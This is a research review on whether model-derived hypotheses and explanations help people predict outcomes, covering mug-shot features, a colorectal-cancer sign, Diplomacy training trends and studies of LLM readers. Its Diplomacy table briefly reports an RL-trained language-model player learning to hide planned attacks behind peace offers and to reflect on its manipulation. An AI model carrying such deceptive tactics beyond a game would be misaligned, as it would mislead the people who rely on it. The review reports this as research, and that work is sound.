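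This is the study's clearest case of people learning something from the network, but they were learning to predict the network, which isn't the human gain that a test of hypotheses would measure. The faces were synthetic, so no judge had ever ruled on them, and the "correct" answer was whatever the network predicted. Participants also learned from examples with feedback, before anyone had put the difference into words. The difference between high and low detention risk is much harder to see than age. People who saw faces altered to look older or younger, without being told what had changed, picked the older face 97.8% of the time.

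At the end, participants described the differences in their own words, and three research assistants who did not know the results sorted the descriptions into categories. Nearly 40% of participants mentioned how well-groomed the person looked, and this share did not depend much on which faces they had seen.

To find another feature, Ludwig and Mullainathan had to stop grooming from dominating the pictures. They paired each detained defendant with a released one who had the same grooming score and skin tone, and trained a new network on these pairs, so that grooming could not help it tell the detained from the released. Another 52 people looked at faces altered to raise or lower the new network's predictions, and about 22% of their comments referred to a wide, full or heavy face.

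Both features still predicted detention when new raters scored real photographs for them. Detention rates differed between the top and bottom quarters by 5.5 percentage points for grooming and 7 points for heavy-facedness.

### How much the two features cover

In the study, all the named features together explain 27% of the variation in the network's predictions. Dell and Rambachan treat this figure as a version of coverage and conclude that most of what the algorithm detects is still unnamed. One can also use the published regressions to calculate how well the features predict the judges' real decisions, as a share of the network's performance.

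| What the features have to reproduce | Two new features | New and known features |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the network's predictions | 6% | 27% |
| Network's R-squared for real decisions | 18% | 66% |
| Network's AUC advantage over chance for real decisions | 42% | 81% |

The known features are gender, age, race, skin tone, four impressions that psychologists have studied (attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness) and other people's guesses about who was detained. Gender alone explains 19.5%, which is most of the 27%. Grooming and heavy-facedness raise the total from about 22% to 27%.

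Errors in opposite directions could explain the large differences between the rows. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that some of the variation in the network's predictions may be error unrelated to judges. Facial features that matter to judges won't explain that part, so the 27% figure probably makes the unexplained knowledge look larger than it is. The other two rows may make it look smaller. Heavy-facedness still predicted detention after Ludwig and Mullainathan controlled for the network's prediction, so raters must have seen something the network had missed, which counts in the features' favour in these rows.

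Coverage for the two new features could be 6%, 18% or 42%, so a comparison with human gain would depend heavily on which figure a researcher chose.

### Would the two features help people guess?

Ludwig and Mullainathan did measure an unaided baseline on real photographs, a better one than the headline surveys provide. Participants saw two mug shots of people matched on gender, race and five-year age band, and guessed which defendant the judge had detained. They received $3 plus 5 cents for each correct guess, and learned the right answer after each pair. Over the last 40 of 50 pairs, they were right 51.4% of the time. With this many guesses, the improvement over chance is statistically significant, but it is very small in practice.

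Feedback helped little here, although it had helped a lot with the altered faces. Two real defendants differ in many ways, and the judge's decision depends on many things that a photograph doesn't show, so a learner who sees 50 pairs has little chance of finding a weak pattern.

The ideal test here would have been to tell a new group that judges are more likely to release well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants, then give them the same task. Nobody else seems to have run this test, and Ludwig and Mullainathan do not report one. They also do not report whether the people who reached 67% on altered faces could use what they had learned on real ones.

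The published numbers give some idea of what a retest could find. When Ludwig and Mullainathan combined the raters' scores for both features, the AUC for real decisions was 0.553. Someone who applied the two features as well as the regression does would therefore be right in about 55% of random pairs of a detained and a released defendant, almost 4 points above the 51.4% in the guessing task. The comparison is only approximate because the pairs in that task were matched on gender, race and age.

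A single person would probably gain less, partly because grooming is hard to judge consistently. Each photograph's score in the regression was an average of about 11 ratings, and two people's ratings of the same photograph had a correlation of only 0.14.

If each person judged 40 pairs and all participants were equally skilled, an experiment would need about 61 people per group to detect a gain of 4 points, and about 245 per group to detect a gain of 2. Either size is feasible for researchers who paid 343 people to rate tens of thousands of mug shots.

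The gap between people and the network is also smaller than the network's overall AUC of 0.625 suggests, because the network relies heavily on gender, and the guessing task removes gender as a cue. In a smaller set of 360 observations from pairs matched on gender and race, the network's AUC was 0.576. If its accuracy on the matched pairs is close to that, people without help are only about 6 points behind. A gain of 2 points would then close a third of the gap, although it would add only one correct guess in fifty.

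### What practitioners already knew

Those 360 observations come from a separate test with 15 people who work in a public defender's office and a legal aid society. Ludwig and Mullainathan first asked them how judges decide whom to detain. The participants talked about criminal records, judges' misunderstandings of the law and the social circumstances behind a record. Nobody mentioned appearance apart from race. They then guessed which of two real defendants the judge had detained. When asked afterwards what had mattered in the faces, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face.

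The practitioners' guesses were about as accurate as the network's, with an R-squared of 0.0165 compared with 0.0166. When Ludwig and Mullainathan put both into one regression, the R-squared was 0.0338, slightly more than the sum of the two, so the practitioners and the network used almost entirely different information. With only 15 people, the exact figures are very uncertain, but the pattern is a warning for any teaching experiment. If these practitioners had happened to read the two hypotheses first, a researcher who looked only at accuracy might have concluded that they had learned to use the same information as the network.

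The result also suggests that the two features would be new to experts, which is what Ludwig and Mullainathan ran the test to check. Hypotheses that people already know can't raise their accuracy much, but the practitioners could still learn from these two. Adding the features to a regression on the practitioners' guesses raised the R-squared from 0.0165 to 0.0246. The improvement is in the regression's fit, though, and the practitioners never had the chance to revise their guesses after hearing about the features.

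In another experiment, Ludwig and Mullainathan showed participants pairs of synthetic faces with randomly assigned charges and criminal records, and asked which person they would detain. They also randomly varied how well-groomed or how heavy each face looked. Participants were more likely to detain people with serious records, but also people who were less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. A change in grooming had about the same effect as moving the defendant 4 percentile points in predicted risk of re-arrest, and a change in heavy-facedness had about the same effect as moving the defendant 6 points.

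People therefore respond to both features even when nobody points them out, yet they are poor at guessing how judges will respond to the same kinds of faces. Telling them about grooming might help by making them aware of a reaction they share with judges, without teaching them to see anything new.

### Signs in medical images

The reason to teach people what a network has found is more practical in medicine, because a doctor who can recognize a new sign may be able to use it without the network. Dell and Rambachan report that Obermeyer and colleagues applied the method of altered images to electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and discovered a new marker of sudden cardiac death. Human participants again named what had changed. The lecture does not mention testing whether knowing about the marker helps doctors read electrocardiograms better.

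People can learn a visual category from a short verbal rule, as novices did in Biederman and Shiffrar's chick study, but that rule was found without a network.

People have also learned from networks without any words. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) used a network to select training images for learners and to alter them so that each category's features stood out more. It tested this on similar-looking natural categories, microscope images of tissue samples and close-up images of skin lesions. Learners who trained this way were more accurate in the final test than those who trained normally, and they finished the same number of training trials in 20–23% less time. Nobody told them which features to look for, so the result is not evidence for written hypotheses, but it does show that people can learn some of a network's visual knowledge through images. If a written list fails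 to help, the wording may be at fault, and better pictures might still work.

The closest thing to a test with a stated sign comes from research on bowel cancer. *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (Wulczyn and colleagues, 2021) studied a network that uses tumour images to predict how long patients survive. The network learned from slides that no expert had marked, as the review *SARIFA and Lipid Metabolic Reprogramming in Prostate Cancer* explains. The researchers then grouped similar small patches of the slides and looked for the group that the network associated most strongly with high risk. The patches in that group showed small clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat. The researchers called this the tumour-adipose feature.

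Wulczyn and colleagues asked five people whether each of 200 patches contained the feature.

| Reader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three people who were not anatomic pathologists | 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5% |
| Two anatomic pathologists | 87.0% and 90.5% |

These scores are high, and specialist training made no obvious difference, though five people are too few to say much about that. People evidently agree on the sign far more easily than on grooming in a mug shot.

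The five people only had to recognize the sign, however, and did not predict how long the patient survived. The researchers also did not compare them with people who had not been told about the sign, so we don't know how much being told helped, even with recognition. When the researchers measured by computer how often the sign appeared in a patient's slides, it was strongly related to survival. A pathologist who looks for the sign could plausibly predict survival better, but that depends on how much it adds to what pathologists already consider.

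The two pathologists gave the same answer for 93.5% of the patches, so they agreed with each other more often than either agreed with the network's grouping. One differed from the grouping on 26 of the 200 patches and the other on 19, and the figures imply that 16 of these mistakes were shared. Their error consistency, as Geirhos and colleagues measure it, is about 0.68, where 0 would mean no more agreement than chance. The pathologists seem to have had the same idea of what the sign is, and it differed slightly from the network's. Either the description had lost something, or the grouping had misplaced some patches.

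Later work has applied the sign to more than small patches. *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* reports that a further study with pathologists confirmed that people can learn it. This doesn't establish whether pathologists predict survival better after learning it.

The same review describes a very similar sign, called SARIFA, which pathologists found with a microscope in the year that Wulczyn and colleagues published theirs. A bowel tumour has SARIFA if at least five of its cells directly touch fat cells. The similarity is good evidence that the network had found something real. It also means that a pathologist could learn to look for tumour cells beside fat from either source, probably with much the same benefit.

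## When machines and people are tested on the same hypotheses, do the results agree?

The results agree only in part, and the evidence is limited. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested hypotheses from one project with experts, language models and people doing a prediction task. The experts liked most of the hypotheses. The language models predicted better with most of the hypotheses that came from grouped autoencoder features. People predicted better with eight of the 18 hypotheses they tried and worse with the other ten.

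### How a language model's play changed

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory, largely by making and breaking agreements. Yan and colleagues trained a language model to play it over 25 rounds of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns the most points. They wanted to know how its play had changed, so the outcome to predict is whether a game excerpt comes from early or late in training. The study can't give a coverage score because it has no separate predictor whose knowledge the hypotheses should express.

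To produce some of the hypotheses, a language model summarized each game and then each round of training, and a stronger model read the summaries and proposed trends. Others came from a sparse autoencoder with about 262,000 features. Yan and colleagues ran the game transcripts through it, picked out features whose activity rose or fell during training, and had a language model describe them. Many features meant little on their own, so a language model also grouped similar ones into broader hypotheses. For example, it combined four features, including references to Napoleon and aristocratic titles, into the hypothesis that the player increasingly adopts an imperial persona.

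Three developers of the training setup rated 54 hypotheses without knowing which method had produced them. They judged whether each was helpful, meaning they would want to explore it further, and whether they could apply it to new examples without ambiguity. They rated 90% of the hypotheses from summaries as helpful, compared with 85% of those from grouped features and 63% of those from single features.

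Three language models then acted as readers. Each saw two excerpts of 250 tokens (a little under 200 words), one from the first five rounds of training and one from the last five, and had to say which came later, once with a hypothesis and once without. Accuracy rose significantly for 26 of 29 hypotheses from grouped features (90%), 9 of 20 from single features (45%) and 3 of 14 from summaries (21%). The counts for single features and summaries are hard to check. Yan and colleagues list nine individual results from these two sources, and none is significant. One is a gain of 35 points, which should be significant with the 50 pairs they describe, unless they corrected for multiple tests.

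Without a hypothesis, the three models hardly agreed with one another beyond chance, with a kappa of 0.04. With one, kappa rose to 0.61, and when all three gave the same answer they were right 97% of the time. They were clearly using what they had read.

### Which hypotheses helped people

For the human test, Yan and colleagues recruited 32 people and chose 18 hypotheses, 12 from grouped features and 6 from summaries. Each person judged five pairs of excerpts without help and then the same five pairs with hypotheses. Without help, people judged about 48% of the pairs correctly, which is no better than guessing.

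| With training, the player… | Source | Accuracy with hypothesis | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| claims territory ("my territory", "your domain") | Features | 100% | +52 |
| concentrates on attacking Germany | Summaries | 89% | +41 |
| adopts an imperial persona | Features | 83% | +35 |
| issues ultimatums | Features | 80% | +32 |
| builds coalitions against shared enemies | Features | 75% | +27 |
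| analyses other players' incentives | Features | 71% | +23 |
| asserts military strength | Features | 62% | +15 |
| reflects on its own manipulation | Features | 60% | +12 |
| offers explicit exchanges | Features | 46% | −2 |
| proposes formal non-aggression pacts | Features | 33% | −15 |
| takes a defiant or dictatorial tone | Summaries | 33% | −15 |
| produces more garbled text | Features | 29% | −19 |
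| makes fewer errors with its software tools | Features | 25% | −23 |
| hides planned attacks behind peace offers | Summaries | 25% | −23 |
| takes more risks in its opening moves | Summaries | 22% | −26 |
| suffers fewer early eliminations | Summaries | 20% | −28 |
| negotiates in foreign languages | Features | 20% | −28 |
| struggles less to submit valid orders | Summaries | 0% | −48 |

According to the paper's abstract, even features that seem helpful "may be worse than useless to humans". Average accuracy across the 18 hypotheses was 48.5%, so the gains and losses almost cancel out. Hypotheses from grouped features raised accuracy by about 9 points on average, while those from summaries lowered it by about 16.

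Two of the hypotheses have much the same content but had opposite results. People were 80% accurate after reading that ultimatums become more common, but 33% accurate after reading that the player's tone becomes more defiant or dictatorial. The full wording of the second hypothesis also mentions ultimatums. The difference could come from the wording or from the excerpts paired with each hypothesis.

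All three hypotheses about a behaviour becoming rarer did badly. To use one, a reader has to find the excerpt with the behaviour and then choose the other excerpt. A reader who finds the invalid orders but forgets to reverse the answer will get every pair wrong, which may be how accuracy fell to 0%.

### How far to trust the human numbers

With 32 people and five aided questions each, the study has at most 160 aided answers, an average of fewer than nine for each of the 18 hypotheses. If a hypothesis is useless and gets eight guessed answers, there is a 29% chance that at least six are right or at least six are wrong. If all 18 hypotheses were useless, about five would therefore have an accuracy of 75% or more, or 25% or less. The actual number is 11, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole spread, but it could easily account for several of the individual results.

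The changes in the table also have a weak baseline. Yan and colleagues describe a comparison on identical pairs, but subtracting the change from the accuracy gives about 48% in every row, so they seem to have used one overall baseline for all the hypotheses. If the pairs for a particular hypothesis were unusually difficult, people may have done badly on them even before reading it. With only five pairs per hypothesis, a few odd excerpts could turn an apparent benefit into apparent harm.

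The choice of excerpts matters even more. For a hypothesis that a behaviour increases with training, the late excerpt came from passages chosen because they showed the behaviour, while the early excerpt was random. Suppose imperial language appears in 5% of early excerpts and 15% of late ones. In a random pair, usually neither excerpt contains any, so a reader who applies the hypothesis perfectly and guesses when it doesn't separate the two will be right 55% of the time. If the late excerpt always contains imperial language, the same reader will be right 97.5% of the time.

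A false hypothesis would pass this test too. If imperial language were equally common throughout training, at 10%, the hypothesis would be useless on random pairs but still give 95% accuracy on pairs chosen this way. The test therefore mainly measures whether readers can recognize the behaviour, and gives little evidence of how well the behaviour predicts the stage of training. Someone monitoring a real training run would see ordinary excerpts and gain much less than 52 points.

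Yan and colleagues compared chosen excerpts with random ones using the language-model readers. The average gain for hypotheses from summaries was 8.3 points either way, and the average gain for features was 8 points with chosen excerpts and 7 with random ones. This is some evidence that the choice of excerpts does not create the whole effect. However, the comparison has no separate figures for grouped features, whose largest gains were between 34 and 53 points.

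Selection should have made the task easier for people, which makes the poor results more surprising. But selection didn't always work, and several of the pairs for the hypothesis about foreign languages contained no foreign language.

### Where the three tests agree

| Source of hypotheses | Experts called them helpful | Language models improved significantly | People's average change |
|---|---|---|---|
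| Summaries | 90% | 21% | −16.5 points |
| Grouped features | 85% | 90% | +9 points |
| Single features | 63% | 45% | not tested |

The language models predicted the human result better than the experts' ratings did. The experts slightly preferred the hypotheses from summaries, but both people and language models did much better with those from grouped features. The experts had no reason to consider whether a trend over whole games would be visible in a short excerpt. Early elimination, for example, usually isn't visible in one.

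The agreement is weaker for individual hypotheses. Three hypotheses from grouped features can be clearly identified in both sets of results. The one about an imperial persona raised accuracy by 47 points for language models and 35 for people, and the one about territory raised it by 42 points for language models and 52 for people. The one about foreign languages raised the language models' accuracy by 34 points but lowered people's by 28.

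Yan and colleagues also added ten of the hypotheses, with examples, to the instructions of a model that had not been trained on the game, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. Three of the ten, those about explicit exchanges, non-aggression pacts and risky openings, had failed to help people. A description can be useful as an instruction even if readers can't use it to date an excerpt. The evidence for the improvement is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.006 suggests, because that value fits 20 games per condition. The paper describes ten games per condition, which would give a p-value of about 0.05.

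### Feeling helped

People can also feel that they understand a model much better even though their predictions of its behavior barely improve. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. In one example, GPT-4 had answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. Participants had to guess how it would answer if the Oscars had the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. They rated their confidence and guessed, and later did both again after seeing GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

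Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Confidence rose about two-thirds of the way from its starting point to the top of its scale, and accuracy about a twentieth of the way to 100%. The accuracy gain could easily be chance in a study of this size. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but these figures are weak support for that conclusion.

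The effect depended on how the follow-up question differed from the original. People's accuracy rose from 76% to 82% when the follow-up only added background facts, and from 36% to 40% when it changed a basic assumption, as in the bowling example. On follow-up questions that language models had written freely, the changes ranged from −2 to +1 points.

Participants' comments suggest how an explanation can raise confidence without improving a prediction. Some people focused on a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the new question, and a few abandoned a correct guess because of it. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this as a sign of what GPT-4 would say about police officers.

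No group saw the questions twice without explanations, so part of the rise in confidence may come from familiarity. The participants were also predicting a model's answers, not events in the world. Still, the result is a good reason not to use people's reports that an explanation helped them as a measure of human gain.

Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to language models, whose accuracy seemed to improve far more than people's. With GPT-4's explanations, the stronger of two readers, GPT-4.1, gained about 17 points on average. However, it could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to guess. The explanations led GPT-4.1 to attempt about 17% more of the questions, but its accuracy on those it attempted rose by less than 3 points.

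Scoring each refusal as a coin toss would be fairer. GPT-4.1 then gains about 9 points, compared with 2 for people. Most of the apparent difference comes from the scoring. The explanations made GPT-4.1 more willing to answer, much as they made people more confident. Its predictions were also a poor guide to individual people's answers. Across the two readers, language models and people gave the same answer to only about 60% of the questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

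### An experiment on blood alcohol

Researchers would save a lot of money if language models could at least show which explanations work best for people. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) is one of the human experiments they have tried to reproduce with these models. It taught 127 people to predict whether an app would judge a drinker to be over the legal limit for driving. The app used a standard formula with five inputs: units of alcohol, body weight, gender, how long the person had been drinking, and whether they had a full stomach.

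Participants first judged 40 cases and saw the correct answer after each. One group also read what would have changed the result, which Warren and colleagues call a counterfactual explanation. For example, they read that a drinker called John would have been within the limit after 3 units instead of 4. Another group read a causal explanation, such as that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases with no explanations or feedback.

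| Group | Accuracy | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanations | 63.6% | 27.8 |
| Causal explanations | 61.4% | 22.8 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 |

The accuracy figures combine both sets of 40 cases, so they don't only measure how well people predicted once the explanations were gone. However, Warren and colleagues found that the effect of the explanations did not differ significantly between the two phases. Only the difference between counterfactual explanations and the control was statistically significant. Since the control group had also studied cases with answers, this comparison is close to Michie's ultra-strong criterion. The formula always predicts the app's output correctly, so counterfactual explanations closed about 11% of the gap between the control group and perfect prediction.

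People were slightly more accurate with causal explanations than with the bare statement of the result, but they liked the causal explanations less, so satisfaction again did not follow accuracy.

### Most language models reproduce the direction

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested whether 14 language models would rank explanations as people do. They adapted five human studies, including the one on blood alcohol. For that study, they used the figures from its later journal version, *Categorical and Continuous Features in Counterfactual Explanations of AI Systems* (Warren, Byrne and Keane, 2024).

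Kenny and colleagues tested the language models on an invented rule with five inputs, called X1 to X5, instead of the alcohol formula, which was probably in the models' training data. Each model received five solved cases, with counterfactual explanations, causal explanations or neither, and then answered 300 questions in each condition.

For 13 of the 14 models, the ranking of the three conditions correlated positively with the human ranking, and for eight it matched exactly. With only three conditions, a random ranking would correlate positively half the time and match exactly one time in six. Thirteen is well above the seven expected by chance, but the models are not independent, since several come from the same company.

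Exact matches with the human ranking are less important than they seem, because the human experiment did not establish where causal explanations rank. It did establish that counterfactual explanations beat the control, and all 13 models with a positive correlation reproduced that result. The other model tested, Gemma 3 27B, ranked the control above counterfactual explanations.

A language model can reproduce a ranking even if its accuracy is nothing like people's. Write $\mu_i$ for people's accuracy with explanation $i$ and $\epsilon_i$ for the difference between the model's accuracy and theirs. Kenny and colleagues show that the model is certain to put two explanations in the human order if

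$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

Suppose a model scores 80% in the control condition and 84% with counterfactual explanations, about 20 points better than people in both. Its advantage differs by only 0.6 points between the conditions, much less than the human difference of 4.6 points, so the order of the conditions stays the same. The smaller the human difference, the more easily a change in the model's advantage can reverse that order. Across 26 comparisons from four of the human studies, the language models reproduced larger differences more often, with a correlation of 0.54.

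### Readers that can do without the explanation

Two months earlier, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that a language model can score well as a reader while making little use of the explanations. Their readers had to predict a text classifier's output, such as the profession it would assign to the subject of a short biography. Half of the test items were ones the classifier got wrong, so a reader who always gave the true answer would score 50%.

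On several datasets, readers scored above 70% knowing only the task and the names of the possible answers, without explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. They must therefore have anticipated at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes from general knowledge, presumably because some texts mislead most readers in the same way. Explanations added little on these datasets. In a task that involved telling dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, one method described the concept for dentists with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another gave "scholarship" and "professor" as a concept that counted against the dentist label. The average score was 71.2% with each method.

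One remedy is to replace the names of the answers with "Class 0" and "Class 1", so that the reader can't just classify the text. Poché and colleagues tried this with an explanation that only revealed which profession each number stood for. It beat every real explanation method, so an explanation can score high by revealing what the labels mean, even if it contains nothing about how the classifier works.

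Poché and colleagues used models with at most 15 billion parameters and no extended reasoning as readers, so larger models may make more use of explanations. They also caution that their results do not prove the readers ignored the explanations entirely.

### How both findings can hold

The two papers' tasks differed in how easily a language model could answer without using the explanation. A model that has read millions of biographies can recognize a dentist without help, but that reading won't help it work out what follows from X1 and X2 under an invented rule. For that, it has to use the cases and explanations in front of it. Kenny and colleagues also tried biographies but, like Poché and colleagues, found that their language models did so well without help that there was little room for improvement. They left that task out of their main results.

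The papers also measure different things. Poché and colleagues looked at how much an explanation changes a reader's answers, while Kenny and colleagues looked at the order of average scores. If a reader answers 95 of 100 questions from prior knowledge, the explanation can affect only the other five. A good explanation might raise the reader's score from 80 to 83, and a poor one from 80 to 81. Although the reader rarely used either explanation, its scores would still rank them correctly, provided there are enough questions to separate such small differences from noise.

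Even a correct ranking may have different causes in people and machines. In the test with the invented rule, each counterfactual explanation was another solved case with the opposite answer, so models in that condition had ten solved cases to learn from, while models in the other conditions had five. They could do better just because they had more data. People who read about John's 3 units also got an extra case, but nobody knows whether the extra case is what helped them.

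A language-model reader's results are most likely to predict human results if the model can't do the task from prior knowledge, the difference between the lists is large, and people and machines answer the same questions under the same rules. Poché and colleagues recommend using several language models, choosing new or difficult tasks, and including an explanation that only leaks the answer labels. For headlines, researchers could also give the reader reversed hypotheses. If its accuracy doesn't fall, it is probably relying on prior knowledge about clicks.

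The language models that served as readers in the Diplomacy study would have passed some of these checks. Their answers without a hypothesis showed almost no common knowledge of the task, and the hypotheses clearly changed their answers. Yet the models gained 34 points from the hypothesis about foreign languages, while people lost 28. People can presumably recognize French or Italian, so the difference may come from the pairs they were given. The models had about 50 pairs. People had five, and could only guess on several of them because there was nothing to recognize. An accuracy of 20% may mean one correct answer out of five or two out of ten. To find out whether people and machines differ here, researchers would have to give both the same pairs, and many more than five.

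## Why can coverage and human gain come apart?

Suppose a list contains one hypothesis, and the headline it favours wins 70% of pairs. A checker reads the feature correctly in 95% of pairs, and its mistakes have nothing to do with which headline won. When it misreads a pair, it picks the opposite headline, which is the right answer in the 30% of pairs where the rule fails. Its accuracy is therefore

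$$0.95 \times 0.70 + 0.05 \times 0.30 = 0.68$$

A person who reads the feature correctly in only 80% of pairs gets

$$0.80 \times 0.70 + 0.20 \times 0.30 = 0.62$$

If the predictor is right 75% of the time and a naive guess is right 50% of the time, coverage is 18/25, or 72%. The human result depends on how good the person was to begin with.

| Unaided accuracy | Accuracy following the rule | Human gain | Share of the gap closed |
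|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 62% | +7 points | 35% |
| 60% | 62% | +2 points | 13% |
| 65% | 62% | −3 points | −30% |

Coverage is 72% in every row. If *v* is how often the rule is right and *q* is how often a reader sees the feature correctly, the reader's accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (2q-1)\left(v-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The checker keeps 18 points of the rule's 20-point advantage over chance, and the person keeps 12. Someone who is already right 65% of the time would have to read the feature correctly in 87.5% of pairs to do equally well by following the rule.

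### Knowing a cue, reading it and weighting it

This person knows the rule, follows it every time and loses accuracy only by misreading headlines. Real readers can also fail in other ways, and psychologists have a standard tool for telling some of these apart. It comes from Egon Brunswik, who described people as using a "lens" of cues to judge what they can't observe. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) gives the example of a tourist who estimates the height of a skyscraper from its number of floors and the height of the buildings around it. The tourist gives each cue a weight, which may not match the cue's *validity*, meaning how closely it tracks the true height.

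Researchers fit two regressions to the same cues, one to predict the outcome and one to predict the person's judgements. The correlation between judgements and outcome is then

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

- $R_e$ measures how well the cues predict the outcome.
- $R_s$ measures how well the cues predict the person's judgements, so it is high for someone who uses them the same way every time.
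- $G$ is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions. It is 1 if the person weights the cues as they deserve.
- $C$ is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive if the person knows something useful that isn't among the cues.

In the worked example, $R_e$ is 0.4, $R_s$ is 0.6, $G$ is 1 and $C$ is 0, so $r_a$ is 0.24. When both headlines are equally likely to win, that correlation corresponds to 62% accuracy. A person's accuracy depends on all four terms, but coverage depends only on the equivalent of $R_e$, with the checker supplying the cues.

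Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, combined 31 studies of tasks such as predicting cancer survival or advertising sales. On average, $G$ was 0.63, $R_e$ 0.73 and $R_s$ 0.77, and judgements correlated 0.39 with the outcome. The product of the three averages is 0.35. It would be 0.56 if people weighted the cues perfectly ($G = 1$) and 0.46 if they were perfectly consistent ($R_s = 1$). People therefore usually have more to gain from learning which cues matter than from becoming more consistent, which is encouraging for lists of hypotheses. Correcting for unreliable measurement raises $G$ to 0.77 and $R_s$ to 0.85, so both shortfalls are probably smaller than they look.

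The equation has no separate term for misreading a cue, because researchers normally enter cue values they have measured themselves. Random misreading lowers $R_s$, just as carelessness does. An experiment on hypotheses can separate the two by asking people to mark whether each feature is present as well as to pick a winner. Comparing their marks with the checker's shows how well they read the features, and regressing their answers on their own marks shows how they weight the features.

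A reader can have information and still use it badly. *Represented but misread* (2026) applied the lens equation to language models that judged whether short chat messages came from a person or an AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity weighted the cues sensibly, with a $G$ of 0.69 to 0.78. After post-training, the later stage that teaches a model how to respond, the answers of most models weighted the cues backwards, with a $G$ between −0.49 and −0.61. The paper notes that the classifiers were bound to do well because they learned from the true answers, so their result shows only that the cues were present. On hotel reviews, the post-trained models trusted long, detailed reviews, although length and detail had almost no validity, and ignored first-person pronouns, the most valid single cue. A list of hypotheses could greatly help a reader that misweights cues in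 this way, even if it gave the reader no new information.

### The feature is hard to see

A checker and a person can read the same words in a hypothesis and look for different things. Raters in the mug-shot study barely agreed about grooming, and it became a usable variable only when their ratings were averaged. A person working alone to apply the hypothesis has no such average.

Machines and people may also notice different things. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compares the reasons 19 models gave for judging portraits real or artificial with the reasons people ticked on a checklist. The models mentioned the eyes in 10.3% of their explanations, while 42.8% of people ticked them. The models referred to smoothness and texture more often than people did. The comparison is only rough, because these percentages count different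 things and the stated reasons may not be the real ones. But a hypothesis about skin texture could easily score well with a machine checker and be of little use to someone looking at the same portrait on a phone.

Researchers can test whether perception is the problem by showing one group the checker's mark beside each item, so that people don't have to find the feature themselves. If perception is the problem, accuracy in the worked example should rise from 62% to 68%. If it stays at 62%, something else is the cause. Another group could practise recognizing the feature, with feedback on whether it is present but never on which headline won. If that recovers most of the six-point gap, people can learn to see the feature, and the written description lacked enough detail.

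### People already use the feature

Coverage counts everything a hypothesis adds to a naive guess, including what every reader already knows, which human gain excludes.

A list of the best signs of lying might have respectable coverage, at least against a predictor limited to the same signs, and still teach people very little because the signs are weak. People are poor at detecting lies, which could be because they look for the wrong signs or because liars give few good signs away. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) used the lens model to compare these explanations, starting with 66 behavioural cues in 153 samples. People strongly associated lying with seeming incompetent, for instance (a correlation of 0.59). The paper concluded that people rarely rely on the wrong cues and that the weakness of the cues is the main limit on their accuracy.

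Ai met the same obstacle when teaching people noughts-and-crosses strategies that a program had learned. Three trials, with undergraduates, school pupils and online workers, found no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, so there was little left to teach them. The pupils seemed overwhelmed by the amount of information. For later trials, Ai disguised the game so that people would be less likely to draw on their experience.

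The test for this cause needs only people's unaided answers. Regressing those answers on the checker's marks shows how much weight people already give each feature. If people already favour headlines that withhold a key detail about as strongly as the click data justify, telling them to do so shouldn't change much. If they ignore the feature or weigh it in the wrong direction, telling them about it could improve their answers.

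### People can't weigh many hypotheses at once

A reader who doesn't know the regression's weights might just count how many hypotheses point each way. Suppose a list contains one hypothesis that is right 70% of the time and two that are right 55% of the time, with independent errors. A regression would follow the strong hypothesis whenever they disagreed and be right 70% of the time, but a reader who follows the majority would be right only 65% of the time. This reader would do better with the strong hypothesis alone, even though the full list has at least as much coverage.

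People also apply their own weights inconsistently. Scholten and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 86 studies by Karelaia and Hogarth, which found that people who learned to predict from several cues often did well but didn't apply their rule the same way each time. Scholten and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who didn't yet know much about a task chose cues more by how much they stood out than by how valid they were. A vivid hypothesis about shock or embarrassment may therefore get more weight than a dull one about sentence structure, regardless of which predicts better.

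One can measure how much inconsistency lowers a person's accuracy by replacing the person with a linear model that weights the cues the same way every time. This sets $R_s$ to 1 in the lens equation. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) found in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* that such models were more successful than the people they replaced.

Exact weights may matter less than this suggests. Critics of the regression approach argue that weighting every cue equally often predicts about as well. Before recruiting anyone, researchers can count the checker's marks for and against each headline and compare the accuracy of that count with the regression's. If the accuracies are close, a lack of weights can't explain a small human gain.

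After the experiment, researchers can see why a person scored below the regression used for coverage by comparing three accuracies on the same items: the person's own, that of a regression fitted to the person's answers, and that of the coverage regression. The difference between the first two is due to inconsistency, and the rest is mostly due to poor weights. Fitting a regression to a person takes many answers. Researchers can't fit 20 weights to one person's 14 judgements, so they would have to pool people, which hides differences between them, or use a much shorter list.

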